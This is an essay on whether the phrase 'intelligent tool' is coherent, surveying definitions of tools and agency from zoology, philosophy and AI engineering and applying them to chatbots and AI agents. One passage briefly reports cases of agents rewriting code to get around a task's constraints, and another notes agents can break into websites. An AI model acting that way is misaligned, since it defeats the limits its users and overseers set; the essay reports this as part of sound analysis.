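# Is "Intelligent Tool" a Coherent Concept?

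## The puzzle in the phrase "intelligent tool"

The phrase "intelligent tool" describes an artificial intelligence (AI) system that does work requiring intelligence but remains an instrument of the people who use it. The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955, and people who think the name overstates what the systems can do tend to say that AI is just a tool. Both descriptions are familiar, but whether they fit together is less clear, because intelligence seems to belong to things that act for themselves, while tools seem to be things that others act with.

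In *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* (2026), an essay for the IEEE magazine Technology and Society, the independent adviser Colin Ashruf writes that the word "intelligent" suggests that whatever it describes is "more than a tool", although a tool is "precisely what AI is". Ashruf appeals to ordinary usage. Nobody calls a rock intelligent for surviving millennia of wind and water, but people do call a dog intelligent for responding to its owner's calls, and early humans for sheltering in caves. Ashruf thinks nobody would call a mechanical calculator or a chess computer intelligent, even though the calculator does arithmetic faster than any person and the chess computer beats grandmasters.

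The chess example is the weakest of these, since plenty of people would call a strong chess program intelligent. Still, the dog and the cave-dwellers act on their own account, unlike the rock and the calculator. Ashruf says later in the essay that a machine with truly human-like intelligence would probably need consciousness and agency too. The phrase is therefore puzzling because intelligence appears to require agency, the capacity to act, while being a tool appears to exclude it.

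### Four claims that cannot all be true

With that link written in, the puzzle comes down to four claims:

1. AI systems are intelligent.
2. Whatever is intelligent is an agent.
3. No tool is an agent.
4. AI systems are tools.

Roughly, an agent is something that acts to achieve goals, and a tool is something that people use to achieve theirs. Both definitions are disputed, but they are enough to show why each claim is tempting.

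Claim 1 rests on what the systems do, which now includes work that would take a skilled person days. Claim 2 draws on what people take "intelligent" to mean. In *Reclaiming Intelligence*, Correia objects to "artificial intelligence" because it connotes consciousness and independent reasoning, which Correia thinks machines lack. The objection has force only if people do take "intelligent" to mean something close to an agent.

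Claim 3 has the most explicit defence. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), a critique of popular stories about AI, contrasts agency with being a tool that carries out a purpose set from outside. On this account, agency requires an intention of one's own, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. People who disagree about whether AI is a tool or an agent still treat it as unable to be both. The historian Yuval Harari said in a television interview that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", and Margaryan (2025) replied in *AI is not an agent* that it is a tool and not an agent.

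Claim 4 seems obvious in daily life, where people open a program, use it for a job and close it. *AI Narrative Breakdown* adds that when a system fails to serve its purpose, its makers and operators adjust it until it does.

To see the conflict, take a single system that claims 1 and 4 both cover, and call it S.

- Suppose claims 1, 2 and 3 are true. S is intelligent, so by claim 2 it is an agent. By claim 3 no tool is an agent, so S is not a tool, and claim 4 is false.
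- Suppose claims 1, 2 and 4 are true. S is intelligent, so it is an agent. S is also a tool. At least one tool is therefore an agent, and claim 3 is false.
- Suppose claims 1, 3 and 4 are true. S is a tool, so it is not an agent. S is nevertheless intelligent. At least one intelligent thing is therefore not an agent, and claim 2 is false.
- Suppose claims 2, 3 and 4 are true. S is a tool, so it is not an agent. If it were intelligent, claim 2 would make it one. So S is not intelligent, and claim 1 is false.

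Any three of the claims can be true together, at the price of the one left over. That gives four ways out:

- Deny claim 1: AI systems are not intelligent, however impressive their output, and the name of the field is a misnomer.
- Deny claim 2: a thing can be intelligent, in the sense of being good at solving problems, without being an agent.
- Deny claim 3: a thing can act towards goals and still serve as somebody else's instrument.
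- Deny claim 4: AI systems are agents, and to call them tools is to misdescribe them.

Resolving the conflict requires denying only one of the claims, though someone could deny more. The claims differ in what evidence bears on them. Claims 2 and 3 are about everything intelligent and every tool, so a single counterexample would refute either of them, whether it involved an animal, a soldier, a thermostat or anything else. Claims 1 and 4 are about AI systems, so examples of other things can't settle them.

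The proof also assumes that each word keeps one meaning. This matters most for "agent", because only that word connects the claim about intelligence to the claim about tools. Suppose claim 2 is true in an undemanding sense, in which an agent is anything that selects its outputs to reach some goal, and claim 3 is true only in a demanding sense, in which an agent has goals of its own and is responsible for what it does. Then a person could say all four sentences and be right each time. This is not a fifth way out, because at least one of the four claims is false in any single sense of "agent", but somebody who says all four is not necessarily confused.

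### Language models, chatbots and AI agents

"AI systems" is also a loose term. If claim 1 were true only of some systems and claim 4 only of others, there would be no S and no conflict. Nearly all the systems in the current debate are built on language models, and they differ in exactly the respect that matters to the puzzle.

A language model is a program that, given some text, estimates what comes next. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook from Leiden University, start from the probability of a whole sequence of words, which is a product of smaller predictions. For the sequence "the cat sat", the product is:

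$$P(\text{the cat sat}) = P(\text{the}) \times P(\text{cat} \mid \text{the}) \times P(\text{sat} \mid \text{the cat})$$

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. Early models estimated these probabilities by counting, and usually used only the previous word or two. If "the" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text and "cat" follows it 20 times, the model gives "cat" a 2 per cent chance of coming after "the". Counting fails for long sequences of words, because most of them never occur in any collection and so get a probability of zero. Modern models replace the counts with a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, which can take a long stretch of preceding text into account. To write, the system picks a likely next word or piece of a word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

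The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages in making such a model. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjust its connections whenever it predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. In post-training, they refine the result, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer, or answers in mathematics and programming that pass an automated check. People who say that a language model "only predicts the next word" are right about the form of its output and about pre-training, but they leave out post-training, where developers reward the model for a correct or helpful answer even if it is not the most likely continuation of the text.

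A chatbot is a language model behind a conversational interface, usually with extras such as web search and filters for harmful content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, the product OpenAI built from it and other parts. In the simplest case, a person types a question, the system returns an answer, and the person decides what happens next.

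An AI agent, in the industry's sense, is a model that runs in a loop with software it can operate, such as a web browser or a file system. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that sends the model the task, carries out the action specified in the model's output, feeds the result back as new text and calls the model again. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the loop continues "until a goal is achieved or a budget is exhausted".

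*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) follows one request through several versions of the same agent. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. A plain chatbot would reply with a few paragraphs. One version of the agent drafts a research plan for the user to review, surveys the literature, reads selected works closely, formulates research questions and fetches data to answer them. It checks its references with the user along the way and asks for help when a site requires a login. In the least autonomous version, the user does the planning. The agent suggests search terms once the user opens a search engine, summarises a report on request and offers to complete lines of code.

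The model, the software and the computer are the same in both versions. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, and they sort agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. If they are right, the question "Is this model a tool or an agent?" may have no answer until someone specifies how the model is set up. The system looks a lot like an instrument at the least autonomous level, where the user operates it, and more like a delegate at the level where the user only observes.

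The set-up also changes who does the damage. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, point out that harm from chatbots often occurs when a person acts on their output, such as by running malicious code a model wrote, whereas an AI agent can break into a website itself.

The product label doesn't settle claim 4, though, because engineers do not agree on what "agent" means. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) applies the word to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without access to other software. Staufer and colleagues require a system to work with little oversight, pursue complex goals, change its environment directly and cope with vague instructions across a range of tasks. Even so, they add in a footnote that words like "agentic" and "choose" are shorthand for computational processes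 and do not attribute human-like agency or consciousness to the systems. Engineers also use "tool" in a technical sense, for the software that an AI agent operates, so they can say that an agent uses tools without taking any position on whether the agent is itself somebody's tool.

The nonprofit METR measures what these systems can do now by how long the tasks they can finish would take a human expert. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs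 useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

Results like these make claim 1 harder to dismiss than it was when the best-known example was a chess computer. They bear less directly on claim 4, because a system that does a week's worth of human work by itself is still carrying out an assignment its user gave it.

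### Contradictory, untrue or unwise

Someone who objects to the phrase "intelligent tool" may mean that it contradicts itself, that it doesn't describe the systems people now use, or that it names the wrong goal. An argument for one of these objections often doesn't support another.

Whether the phrase is contradictory depends on claims 2 and 3, neither of which is about AI. Together they entail that nothing is both intelligent and a tool. If both hold because of what the words mean, then "intelligent tool" is like "married bachelor", and no discovery about a machine could make it consistent. If they hold only because nobody happens to have made an intelligent thing that is not an agent, then the phrase is more like "a bicycle that weighs one gram", which makes sense but doesn't describe anything that exists.

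Whether present systems are intelligent tools depends on claims 1 and 4, and therefore on evidence about what the systems do and how people deploy them. The answer could differ between a chatbot and an AI agent, or between this year's products and next year's. Even if the phrase is coherent, it may not describe a given system, either because the system is not intelligent or because it is intelligent but no longer a tool.

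Whether people ought to build such things, or keep AI systems as tools, is a question about values and risks. *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (Ober and Tasioulas, 2024) takes Aristotle's ethics as its guide to AI, and the Institute for Humane Studies summarises its ideal as "intelligent tools" that augment human ability instead of replacing humanity. This is a recommendation, so a description of today's products cannot refute it. Someone who thinks that some AI agents have already stopped being tools might endorse it all the more strongly, while someone who thinks that every present system is a tool might see no objection to building something else. A contradiction in the phrase "intelligent tool" would be a real problem for the recommendation, though, because nobody can build something that fits a contradictory description.

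It is easy to confuse the descriptive question of what AI is with the practical question of what people should do about it. Margaryan describes the tool view as the view that AI is an advanced tool that "should remain firmly under human control", which answers both questions at once. Margaryan also observes that machines currently lack forethought and self-reflection. This supports calling AI a tool, but it gives no reason to keep AI under human control. That needs an argument about what people would lose by giving up control.

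## What makes something a tool

Claim 3 requires a definition of "tool" that excludes agents, and claim 4 requires one that includes AI systems. Zoologists, philosophers and programmers have all proposed definitions, but they disagree about whether even ordinary objects such as dishwashers are tools.

### Tool use in animals

Zoologists needed a definition of a tool to decide which animals use them. *Impacted Bones* (Hurwitz, Almeida-Warren and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a chimpanzee pushes a stick into a termite mound, waits for the termites to bite it, and pulls it out to eat them. The stick is plainly a tool, but it is less clear whether an ape that pounds a fruit against a tree is using the tree as one.

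The most influential definition comes from Benjamin Beck's book *Animal Tool Behavior* (1980), which Shumaker, Walkup and Beck revised in 2011. In the revised version, an animal uses an object as a tool when four things are true:

- The object is not part of the animal's body, and it is either loose or, if attached to something, still free to move.
- The animal uses it to change the form, position or condition of something else, or of itself, more efficiently.
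- The animal holds and handles the object while using it or beforehand.
- The animal is responsible for orienting the object so that it works.

A stone that a bird drops on an egg passes. The tree fails, because the ape can't pick it up or aim it.

These conditions concern only the object's availability and what the user does with it, so what goes on inside the object is irrelevant. An older definition required a tool to be inanimate, but Beck dropped the requirement. According to *Robot tool use* (Qin, Brawer and Scassellati, 2023), he did so because a chimpanzee had hit another with the body of a dead monkey, and he thought a live ape could serve in the same way. The paper's own definition of tool use by robots excludes animate objects again, but for a practical reason. The animate object a robot is most likely to handle is another robot, and a separate field already studies robots that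 work together. That is a sensible way to limit a survey, but it doesn't show that a robot cannot be a tool.

Sources disagree about whether a tool user has to understand anything. According to Qin and colleagues, Beck did not want to count a rat that has learned to press a lever for food as a tool user, because a tool user should understand how the tool leads to the goal. *Response* (2021), part of an exchange about whether dogs that chew sticks are using tools, reports instead that Beck explicitly excluded cognitive processes from the definition. Both readings concern the user's mind rather than the tool's.

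St. Amant and Horton objected that some tools don't alter anything. A wild gorilla, for example, used a stick to test the depth of a pond as it waded across. St. Amant and Horton therefore broadened the definition to include objects that control the flow of information between the user and the surroundings. This matters for software because most software informs people without moving anything.

Zoologists have not agreed on a definition of tool use. In *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory*, Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues (2021) report that the most popular definitions have no criterion in common. *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use* (2008) quotes Beck as saying, after 15 years of trying to define tool use, "I have not been totally successful."

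### Made for a purpose or used for one

Philosophers usually treat tools as a kind of artefact. In the standard definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artifact* traces to Aristotle, an artefact is something that somebody intentionally makes for a purpose by modifying some material. The maker gives the object its function, so a claw hammer is for driving nails even if nobody ever uses it.

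An object can also get a function from its user. Someone who drives in a tent peg with a stone is using the stone as a hammer, though nobody made it for that. The philosopher Randall Dipert calls such a stone an instrument, and reserves "tool" for an instrument that somebody has deliberately modified, for example by grinding it into a better shape. This distinction is hard to maintain because hammering with a stone also modifies it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the stone loses fragments with the first blow and soon becomes round.

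Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, define artefacts by the plans people have for using them, and argue that functions are the wrong starting point. Vermaas and Houkes (2003), in *Developing Plans of Use*, had already described engineering designers as starting with users' goals and working out a series of actions by which users can reach them. Designing a satellite navigation system, for instance, includes working out that the driver will enter an address and follow the spoken directions. Users of a general chatbot devise many of the plans themselves. Its makers meant it to be useful, but did not plan for a particular person rehearsing a difficult conversation with it.

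Martin Heidegger's account of tools in *Being and Time* starts from the experience of someone at work. He calls tools and other useful things *Zeug*, often translated as "equipment", and says a piece of equipment is essentially "something in order to". A hammer is for driving nails, and nails are for holding boards together. Vacura (2025) explains in *More than a tool* that nothing is equipment by itself, because each piece depends on a whole network of other useful things.

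When work goes well, a carpenter uses a hammer without thinking about it, and Heidegger calls the hammer "ready-to-hand". If it breaks, the carpenter stops and inspects it as an object with certain properties, and it becomes "present-at-hand". Apart from the damage, the wood and metal haven't changed. Vacura concludes that whether something is a tool depends partly on its properties and partly on people's attitude to it.

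Vacura then applies the account to machines. A factory robot with a fixed program runs without anyone operating it, but it still exists in order to do a job, so it is still a tool. Systems built on neural networks are harder to classify because nobody can fully predict or explain their behaviour. Vacura compares them to dogs, which people breed and train for their own purposes without controlling them completely. On this view, AI systems are tools in the way that dogs are, and therefore not *just* tools.

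### Dron's five attributes

Jon Dron, in *Just a metatool?*, sets a stricter standard. Dron, a professor at Athabasca University in Canada who studies learning and technology, gives a tool five attributes:

1. It is an object, in a broad sense that includes digital and conceptual objects.
2. Somebody uses it, or designed it, for a purpose.
3. It can extend what an actor, usually a person, is able to do.
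4. The actor may carry out an organised action, or a series of them, with it.
5. Those actions change something other than the tool.

A pen is a tool for writing, but the paper is not, because the paper is what the writer changes. A dish sponge is a tool, while a dishwasher is an appliance because it does the washing by itself, though loading it takes some skill. Dron groups generative AI with the dishwasher because the prompt is the tool and the system does the work. Dron calls the system a "metatool" because it also uses tools of its own, such as programming languages and web crawlers.

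The list alone does not rule out the dishwasher, though. It is an object designed for a purpose, it extends what a household can do, people load and set it in an organised way, and it changes the dishes. Dron excludes it by adding that the user has to organise the main work. But Dron also counts a program that searches the files on one's own computer as a tool, because its results should be completely determinate, even though the program does all the searching. Dron applies two tests, who organises the work and how predictable the result is, and they can give different answers.

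### Wielding and predictability

Both tests came up again on 11 October 2026, when Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, published *"AI" is Not a Tool*. The programmer Huahai replied the next day in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill* (2026). According to Huahai, Hickey argues that language models are automation rather than tools because nobody can wield them, since using one lacks the intention, feedback, direction and expertise that go into using a saw or a chisel.

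Wielding is a real phenomenon with a close counterpart in animal research. Colbourne and colleagues recommend studying "tooling", in which an animal grasps an object and manages its contact with a target, so that body and object work as one system. Some evidence for this comes from macaques, in which the area of space that certain neurons respond to expands during tool use to include the tool as well as the hand.

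But tooling is narrower than tool use. Of the 201 kinds of tool use in Shumaker, Walkup and Beck's catalogue, Colbourne and colleagues could classify only 81 as tooling. Throwing a stone at a target does not qualify, because the thrower has no control over the stone after releasing it. Nobody concludes from this that the stone was not a tool, and if it was one, a user need not keep control of a tool throughout its use.

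The Norwegian political scientist Øyvind Bosnes Engen puts more weight on predictability. *Slutt å kalle KI et verktøy* ("Stop calling AI a tool"; Engen, 2026) describes a tool as a predictable aid in practising a craft. It has no agenda of its own, and the quality of the result depends mainly on the user's skill. A good guitar, for example, does not make a beginner play well. A radio produces beautiful music at the press of a button, but it is not a musical instrument, and the person who pressed the button did not make the music. Engen thinks generative AI is like the radio in this respect and is also unreliable.

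Huahai had already given what is probably the best answer to the point about predictability. Huahai accepts that language models are unpredictable and that this is a serious limitation, but argues that predictability, reliability and simplicity are standards for judging how good a tool is, not whether something is a tool. Likewise, a tool that is hard to control or easy to misuse is still a tool, just as a blunt knife is still a knife. Some tools, such as dice, would even be useless if they were predictable, because people roll them to make a choice that nobody can foresee.

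A tool probably has to be at least a little under its user's control, because it would be odd to say that people used a thing if they had no influence over what it did for them. But chatbots are well above that minimum, because they usually respond to what the user asked.

Huahai also rejects the contrast between tools and automation. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run, does a lot of work without supervision. So does a spreadsheet when it recalculates a column of figures. Programmers still call both tools, and they still decide what goes in and what to do with the output. Huahai sees no reason to treat generating text automatically any differently.

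However, source code determines almost everything about what the finished program will do, while a short prompt leaves most of the choices to the model. Huahai's example of skilled use narrows this difference. A programmer asks a model to explain some code, challenges the explanation, reads the source, tests a proposed change, rejects it and asks again. The programmer is doing far more than someone who presses a button on a radio. Engen also has a reply to this sort of example, which is that contractors do not become tools just because the people who buy their services for an organisation get better at writing specifications with practice.

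Engen is right that skilled direction is not enough to make something a tool. A client can challenge an architect's drawings, reject them and ask for new ones, and the architect is still doing the designing. So the feedback Huahai describes refutes the charge that using a model takes no skill, but it can't be what makes the model a tool.

Engen's skill test appears to exclude calculators, which Engen lists as engineers' tools, because two plus two comes to four whoever presses the keys. Engen could answer that the engineer's real product is a bridge, and that a good bridge takes skill, but a programmer who uses a chatbot could say the same about a finished program. Engen also argues that people get better at a craft by using its tools, whereas doctors who used AI to find early signs of bowel cancer became worse at finding them unaided. But heavy use of a calculator can also weaken mental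 arithmetic, and a calculator is still a tool.

### Six cases

The table applies the main tests to six things. The first column is the zoologists' requirement. The second combines the philosophers' accounts of artefacts with Heidegger's "in order to". The third covers Dron's dishwasher test and Hickey's requirement that a tool be wielded, which are nearly equivalent here. The last two columns are Engen's tests. Most of the answers come from applying the definitions to cases their authors did not discuss.

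| | Held and aimed by the user | Made or used for a purpose | User directs the main work | Predictable | Rewards the user's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Compiler | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite navigation | Partly | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Hardly |
| Driverless taxi | No | Yes | No | Mostly | No |
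| Chatbot | No | Yes | Disputed | No | Disputed |

Satellite navigation is hard to classify because the driver steers but the system chooses the route. Who directs the work therefore depends on whether the main work is driving or finding the way. A phone that gives directions also fits St. Amant and Horton's definition better than Beck's, because it informs the driver without altering anything. In a driverless taxi, the passenger only names the destination, so the taxi looks like one of Dron's appliances.

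Only the hammer passes every test. All six pass the broad test in the second column, as would many other things. Qin and colleagues point out that if a robot uses a tool whenever it uses an object to reach a goal, then a robot standing on a floor is using the floor as a tool. Claim 4 is easy to establish on a definition this broad, but we learn very little about AI from it.

The stricter tests exclude, or may exclude, the chatbot, but the thermostat fails three of them too. It fails because it works by itself, yet hardly anybody would infer that it has intentions or is responsible for the temperature. If a chatbot is not a tool because it works by itself, that alone gives no more reason to attribute intentions or responsibility to it than to a thermostat.

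Designers sometimes use "agent" for things that work by themselves. In *Fait Accompli*, the interaction designer Christopher Noessel calls a hammer a tool because it needs the user's attention and effort for the whole task. A web search, which returns its results at once, is also a tool, but a saved search that runs in the background and sends an alert when it finds something new is an agent. Noessel admits that, by this reasoning, a philosopher could call a light switch an agent. Noessel intends the distinction to help people design better products and does not present it as a testable property of a technology.

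### Tool by role and mere tool

Nearly all these definitions describe a relation between a thing and those who make or use it. The zoologists require a user who holds and aims the object. The artefact theorists require a maker's purpose or a user's plan, and Heidegger requires a place in somebody's activity. Dron and Hickey also consider how a thing operates, but only to determine how the work is divided between it and its user. None of these definitions requires a tool to lack goals of its own, so they give little support to claim 3, that no tool is an agent.

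Engen's condition that a tool has no agenda of its own is the exception, because it concerns the thing itself and could exclude even an obedient agent. But Engen concedes that AI has no agenda in the strict sense, since what looks like the computer's will comes from probability calculations and data. Engen argues that AI might as well have an agenda for people who don't know how a system works or what data went into it. So by Engen's own account, this condition does not exclude AI. If AI is not a tool, that is because it is unpredictable and does not reward skill.

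The word "tool" has two senses. A *tool by role* is anything people use to pursue ends set by someone other than the tool. A *mere tool* is a tool by role that has no goals of its own, bears no responsibility, and has no moral standing, so nobody could wrong it. A hammer is both. The dogs Vacura discusses are tools by role when they guide or guard, but they are not mere tools.

The two senses call for different evidence. Showing that a chatbot is a tool by role only requires looking at who uses it and for what. More than one party may be using it. Dron observes that Amazon's search box promotes what Amazon wants to sell, so if it is anyone's tool, it is Amazon's, even though the shopper types the words. A chatbot could likewise serve both its user's ends and its maker's in the same conversation. To show that it is a mere tool, someone would have to examine the system itself and establish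 that it has no goals, no responsibility and no moral standing, because even constant use does not establish any of these.

The four claims conflict only if "tool" has the same sense in claims 3 and 4. If it means a tool by role, claim 4 is plausible for most present systems, but claim 3 needs an argument that nothing with goals can serve someone else's. If it means a mere tool, claim 3 is close to true by definition, at least for agents with goals of their own, but claim 4 becomes a substantial claim about what AI systems lack. Inferring "it is only a tool" from "people use it as a tool" switches senses without giving a reason.

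Something that is not a tool is not necessarily an agent. Claim 3 rules out anything being both, but a mountain, for example, is neither. Several people who deny that AI is a tool put it in a third category. Hickey calls it automation, and Dron, who calls it a metatool, says that it acts on its users' intentions and not on its own. L. M. Sacasas (2026), in *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, calls it an environment. Hickey does not seem to regard language models as thinking beings. In *Thanks AI!*, a response to a flattering email signed by the model Claude Haiku 4.5, Hickey calls the sender an "idiot robot" and says the email expresses no intention at all.

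Anyone who holds that AI is neither a tool nor an agent has to reject claim 1 or claim 2 as well as claim 4. If AI systems are not agents, then either they are not intelligent, which contradicts claim 1, or something can be intelligent without being an agent, which contradicts claim 2. Hickey's "idiot robot" suggests rejecting claim 1. Dron calls generative AI remarkably capable but denies that it is an independent thinking agent, which fits better with rejecting claim 2.

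## What makes something an agent

Claim 2 is that whatever is intelligent is an agent, and claim 3 is that no tool is an agent. Testing either claim requires a definition of "agent", and the definitions in use range from one that a thermostat meets to some that may exclude most animals. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a tension between engineers and philosophers. AI researchers often call systems agents without assuming that they have an inner life or much moral responsibility, whereas philosophers usually mean something more demanding.

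### From sensing and acting to acting for reasons

The loosest definition in common use comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) quote it in *Defining Agency*. Under this definition, an agent is anything we can regard as sensing its surroundings and acting on them through "effectors", such as motors or switches. A thermostat qualifies because it senses the temperature and switches the boiler on, and an automatic door qualifies too. The definition doesn't mention goals. Russell and Norvig also describe AI as the study of agents, so in their vocabulary AI systems are agents by definition.

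In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed three conditions for agency, which Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) summarise in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Interactivity means that the system and its surroundings affect each other. Autonomy means that the system can change its own state without direct outside control. Adaptability means that it changes its behaviour by learning from past interactions. An ordinary thermostat fails because it doesn't learn, but one that learned a household's routine and started heating before anyone got up might pass. Wissuchek and Zschech point out that the list leaves out goals.

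Barandiaran and colleagues looked for what earlier definitions had in common, and found a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. From this they derived three conditions:

- Individuality: the system defines its own identity, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of what it does in its environment.
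- Normativity: the system regulates its activity according to norms.

Their model is a living cell. A bacterium's metabolism produces the membrane and the other parts that separate it from the water around it. Because it has to keep producing them, sugar is good for it and poisons are bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. When it swims towards sugar, it is the source of the movement. An agent can be the source of a movement without supplying the energy for it. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and adjusts its wings only slightly, but gliding is still something the bird does.

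Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to living things, but their conditions are hard for a machine to meet. A robot counts as one thing because its parts hold together and its designer finds it useful to treat them as a unit. It does not make or maintain itself, and its designer chose what counts as success.

Philosophers have traditionally held that an agent must have beliefs and desires. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed way based on its beliefs and desires. For example, somebody who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, adopts a stricter test of what counts as a belief. A belief must be separate enough from the system's desires that it can combine with different ones, as when the same belief about rain leads a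 walker to take an umbrella and a gardener to leave the hose off. It must also have some internal structure, such as elements that represent objects and their properties, and the system must revise it in response to new evidence.

People can act on beliefs and desires without examining them. For Dung, the highest kind of agency is acting for reasons. Dung proposes that a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or reject them. Dung leaves open whether a system could qualify in other ways, and does not require consciousness. The definition of agency in *AI Narrative Breakdown* is more demanding because it includes conscious decision and responsibility.

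Definitions of agency range from thin to thick. *Thin agency* is taking in information and selecting outputs or actions that tend towards some goal. *Thick agency* is acting for reasons on goals of one's own, with the capacity to question those goals. A chess program has thin agency, and a human adult normally has both. The definitions in between do not fall into a simple order. A bacterium's goals are more its own than a chess program's are, but the chess program is much better at working out how to reach its goal, and neither can question its goals.

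### The intentional stance

Goals and beliefs are not visible, so applying these definitions requires a way to tell when a thing has them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed looking at what helps us predict its behaviour. We can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, from what its designers built it to do, or by treating it as having beliefs and desires and working out what it would do if it acted sensibly on them. Dennett called this last approach the *intentional stance*. In the definition that List quotes, an intentional system is anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way.

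Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its calculations, but can expect it to move its queen out of danger, because it is trying to win. Dung contrasts this with a pocket calculator. Saying that the calculator wants to get its sums right predicts nothing new, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out. A thermostat is close to the borderline. Saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18 correctly predicts that the heating will come on, but a description of the switch predicts this just as simply.

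List expects many people to object that Dennett's definition makes agency depend too much on the interpreter. Dung answers that the stance reveals patterns that are there anyway. A chess program protects its queen in thousands of different positions whether or not anybody describes it as wanting to. Taking the stance also doesn't settle how people should treat a system. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in Tufts Now's *Can AI Be Conscious?* (2025), says Dennett himself argued that we should treat AI as tools and not as colleagues.

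### The robot-painter and the toaster

In *An Agent or a Tool?*, Holtgrave (2025) objects that people typically take the intentional stance towards things they don't know how to use. Holtgrave accepts that somebody could define agency so that AI has it, but asks why we would need to when there is already a human agent who can account for what happened.

Holtgrave imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. The robot draws a single line exactly as the painter intends, but complicated commands often go wrong. With practice, the painter learns how to word the commands and what to expect from them, and the robot becomes another of the painter's tools. A bystander who has watched the robot work later says that it really made the picture. The painter disagrees, because everything the robot did was the painter's own doing. Holtgrave sides with the painter, arguing that a bystander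 with the same practical knowledge would judge the picture by how the painter had used the robot and attribute any flaw to a mistake in using it.

In a simpler case, someone burns their hair trying to dry it with a toaster. Toasters aren't for drying hair, which explains the burn better than saying, as that person might, that the toaster does whatever it wants.

Holtgrave argues that people can use a neural network as a tool even if nobody fully understands what happens inside it. Photographers don't need to know all the physics of a camera, because they can learn by experiment what it will and won't do. A camera gives much the same result each time and a language model doesn't, but Holtgrave doesn't think the model's variation implies a second agent. People who throw dice intend to get a result by chance, and nobody thinks the dice are acting.

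Holtgrave is right that surprise is poor evidence of agency. But the toaster isn't a counterexample to Dennett. It fails his test, because assuming that a toaster does as it pleases doesn't help anyone predict what it will do next.

Systems that plan for hours are a harder test of the objection. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to move a company's booking system to a new database, and leaves it to work overnight. An experienced programmer knows how to word the request, and expects the agent to copy the records, run tests, and find another route if some piece of software is missing. This is the practical knowledge Holtgrave has in mind, but much of it consists of treating the system as pursuing a goal. The programmer couldn't have foreseen the particular detour, not knowing that the software would be missing, but knew the agent would look for one because it was trying to finish the job.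 More experience makes such predictions more accurate, but the programmer still needs to make them.

Someone who knew the mechanism completely could predict every step of the night's work without mentioning goals. But they would miss something if they didn't notice that the agent would have finished by another route if the first had been closed. The same sort of knowledge would also let them predict people without mentioning goals. In a passage that List quotes, Dennett describes a human being as an assemblage of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism.

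Holtgrave also considers a labourer on a building site, who might be both a tool and an agent. If the building failed, Holtgrave says, it would be implausible to explain the failure by the employer's lack of practical knowledge of the labourer. That seems right, but it counts against the general argument. Someone who has employed a labourer for twenty years may be able to predict the labourer's work in detail, yet the labourer is no less an agent. Ignorance therefore can't be what distinguishes the labourer from the robot, and Holtgrave needs to name something that the labourer has and the robot lacks.

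Unwanted behaviour raises the same problem. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) mentions cases in which agents rewrote code to get around the constraints of a task. Holtgrave could blame poor instructions, and sometimes that would be fair. But to prevent this behaviour, a user has to work out what goal it served, because the agent may otherwise find another way to reach it.

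The argument works better as an account of who gets credit. The painter can be the sole author of the picture even if the robot has thin agency, because authorship depends on who is responsible for the work, and thin agency doesn't include responsibility.

### Agency in degrees and in parts

So far the question has been whether something is an agent, as if the answer had to be yes or no. Dung instead gives each system an agency profile, a set of positions on five dimensions:

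- Goal-directedness: there are states that the system aims for in many kinds of situation, and maintains when something disturbs them. At a higher level, the system chooses between actions by estimating the value of their outcomes, instead of repeating whatever has worked before.
- Autonomy: the system starts its own behaviour, without anyone deliberately setting it off. At a higher level, it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer gave it.
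- Efficacy: its behaviour affects the world without somebody else having to act on its output.
- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another to reach a distant goal, and has learned that some outcomes are worth having because they lead to others.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, in the reflective sense described above.

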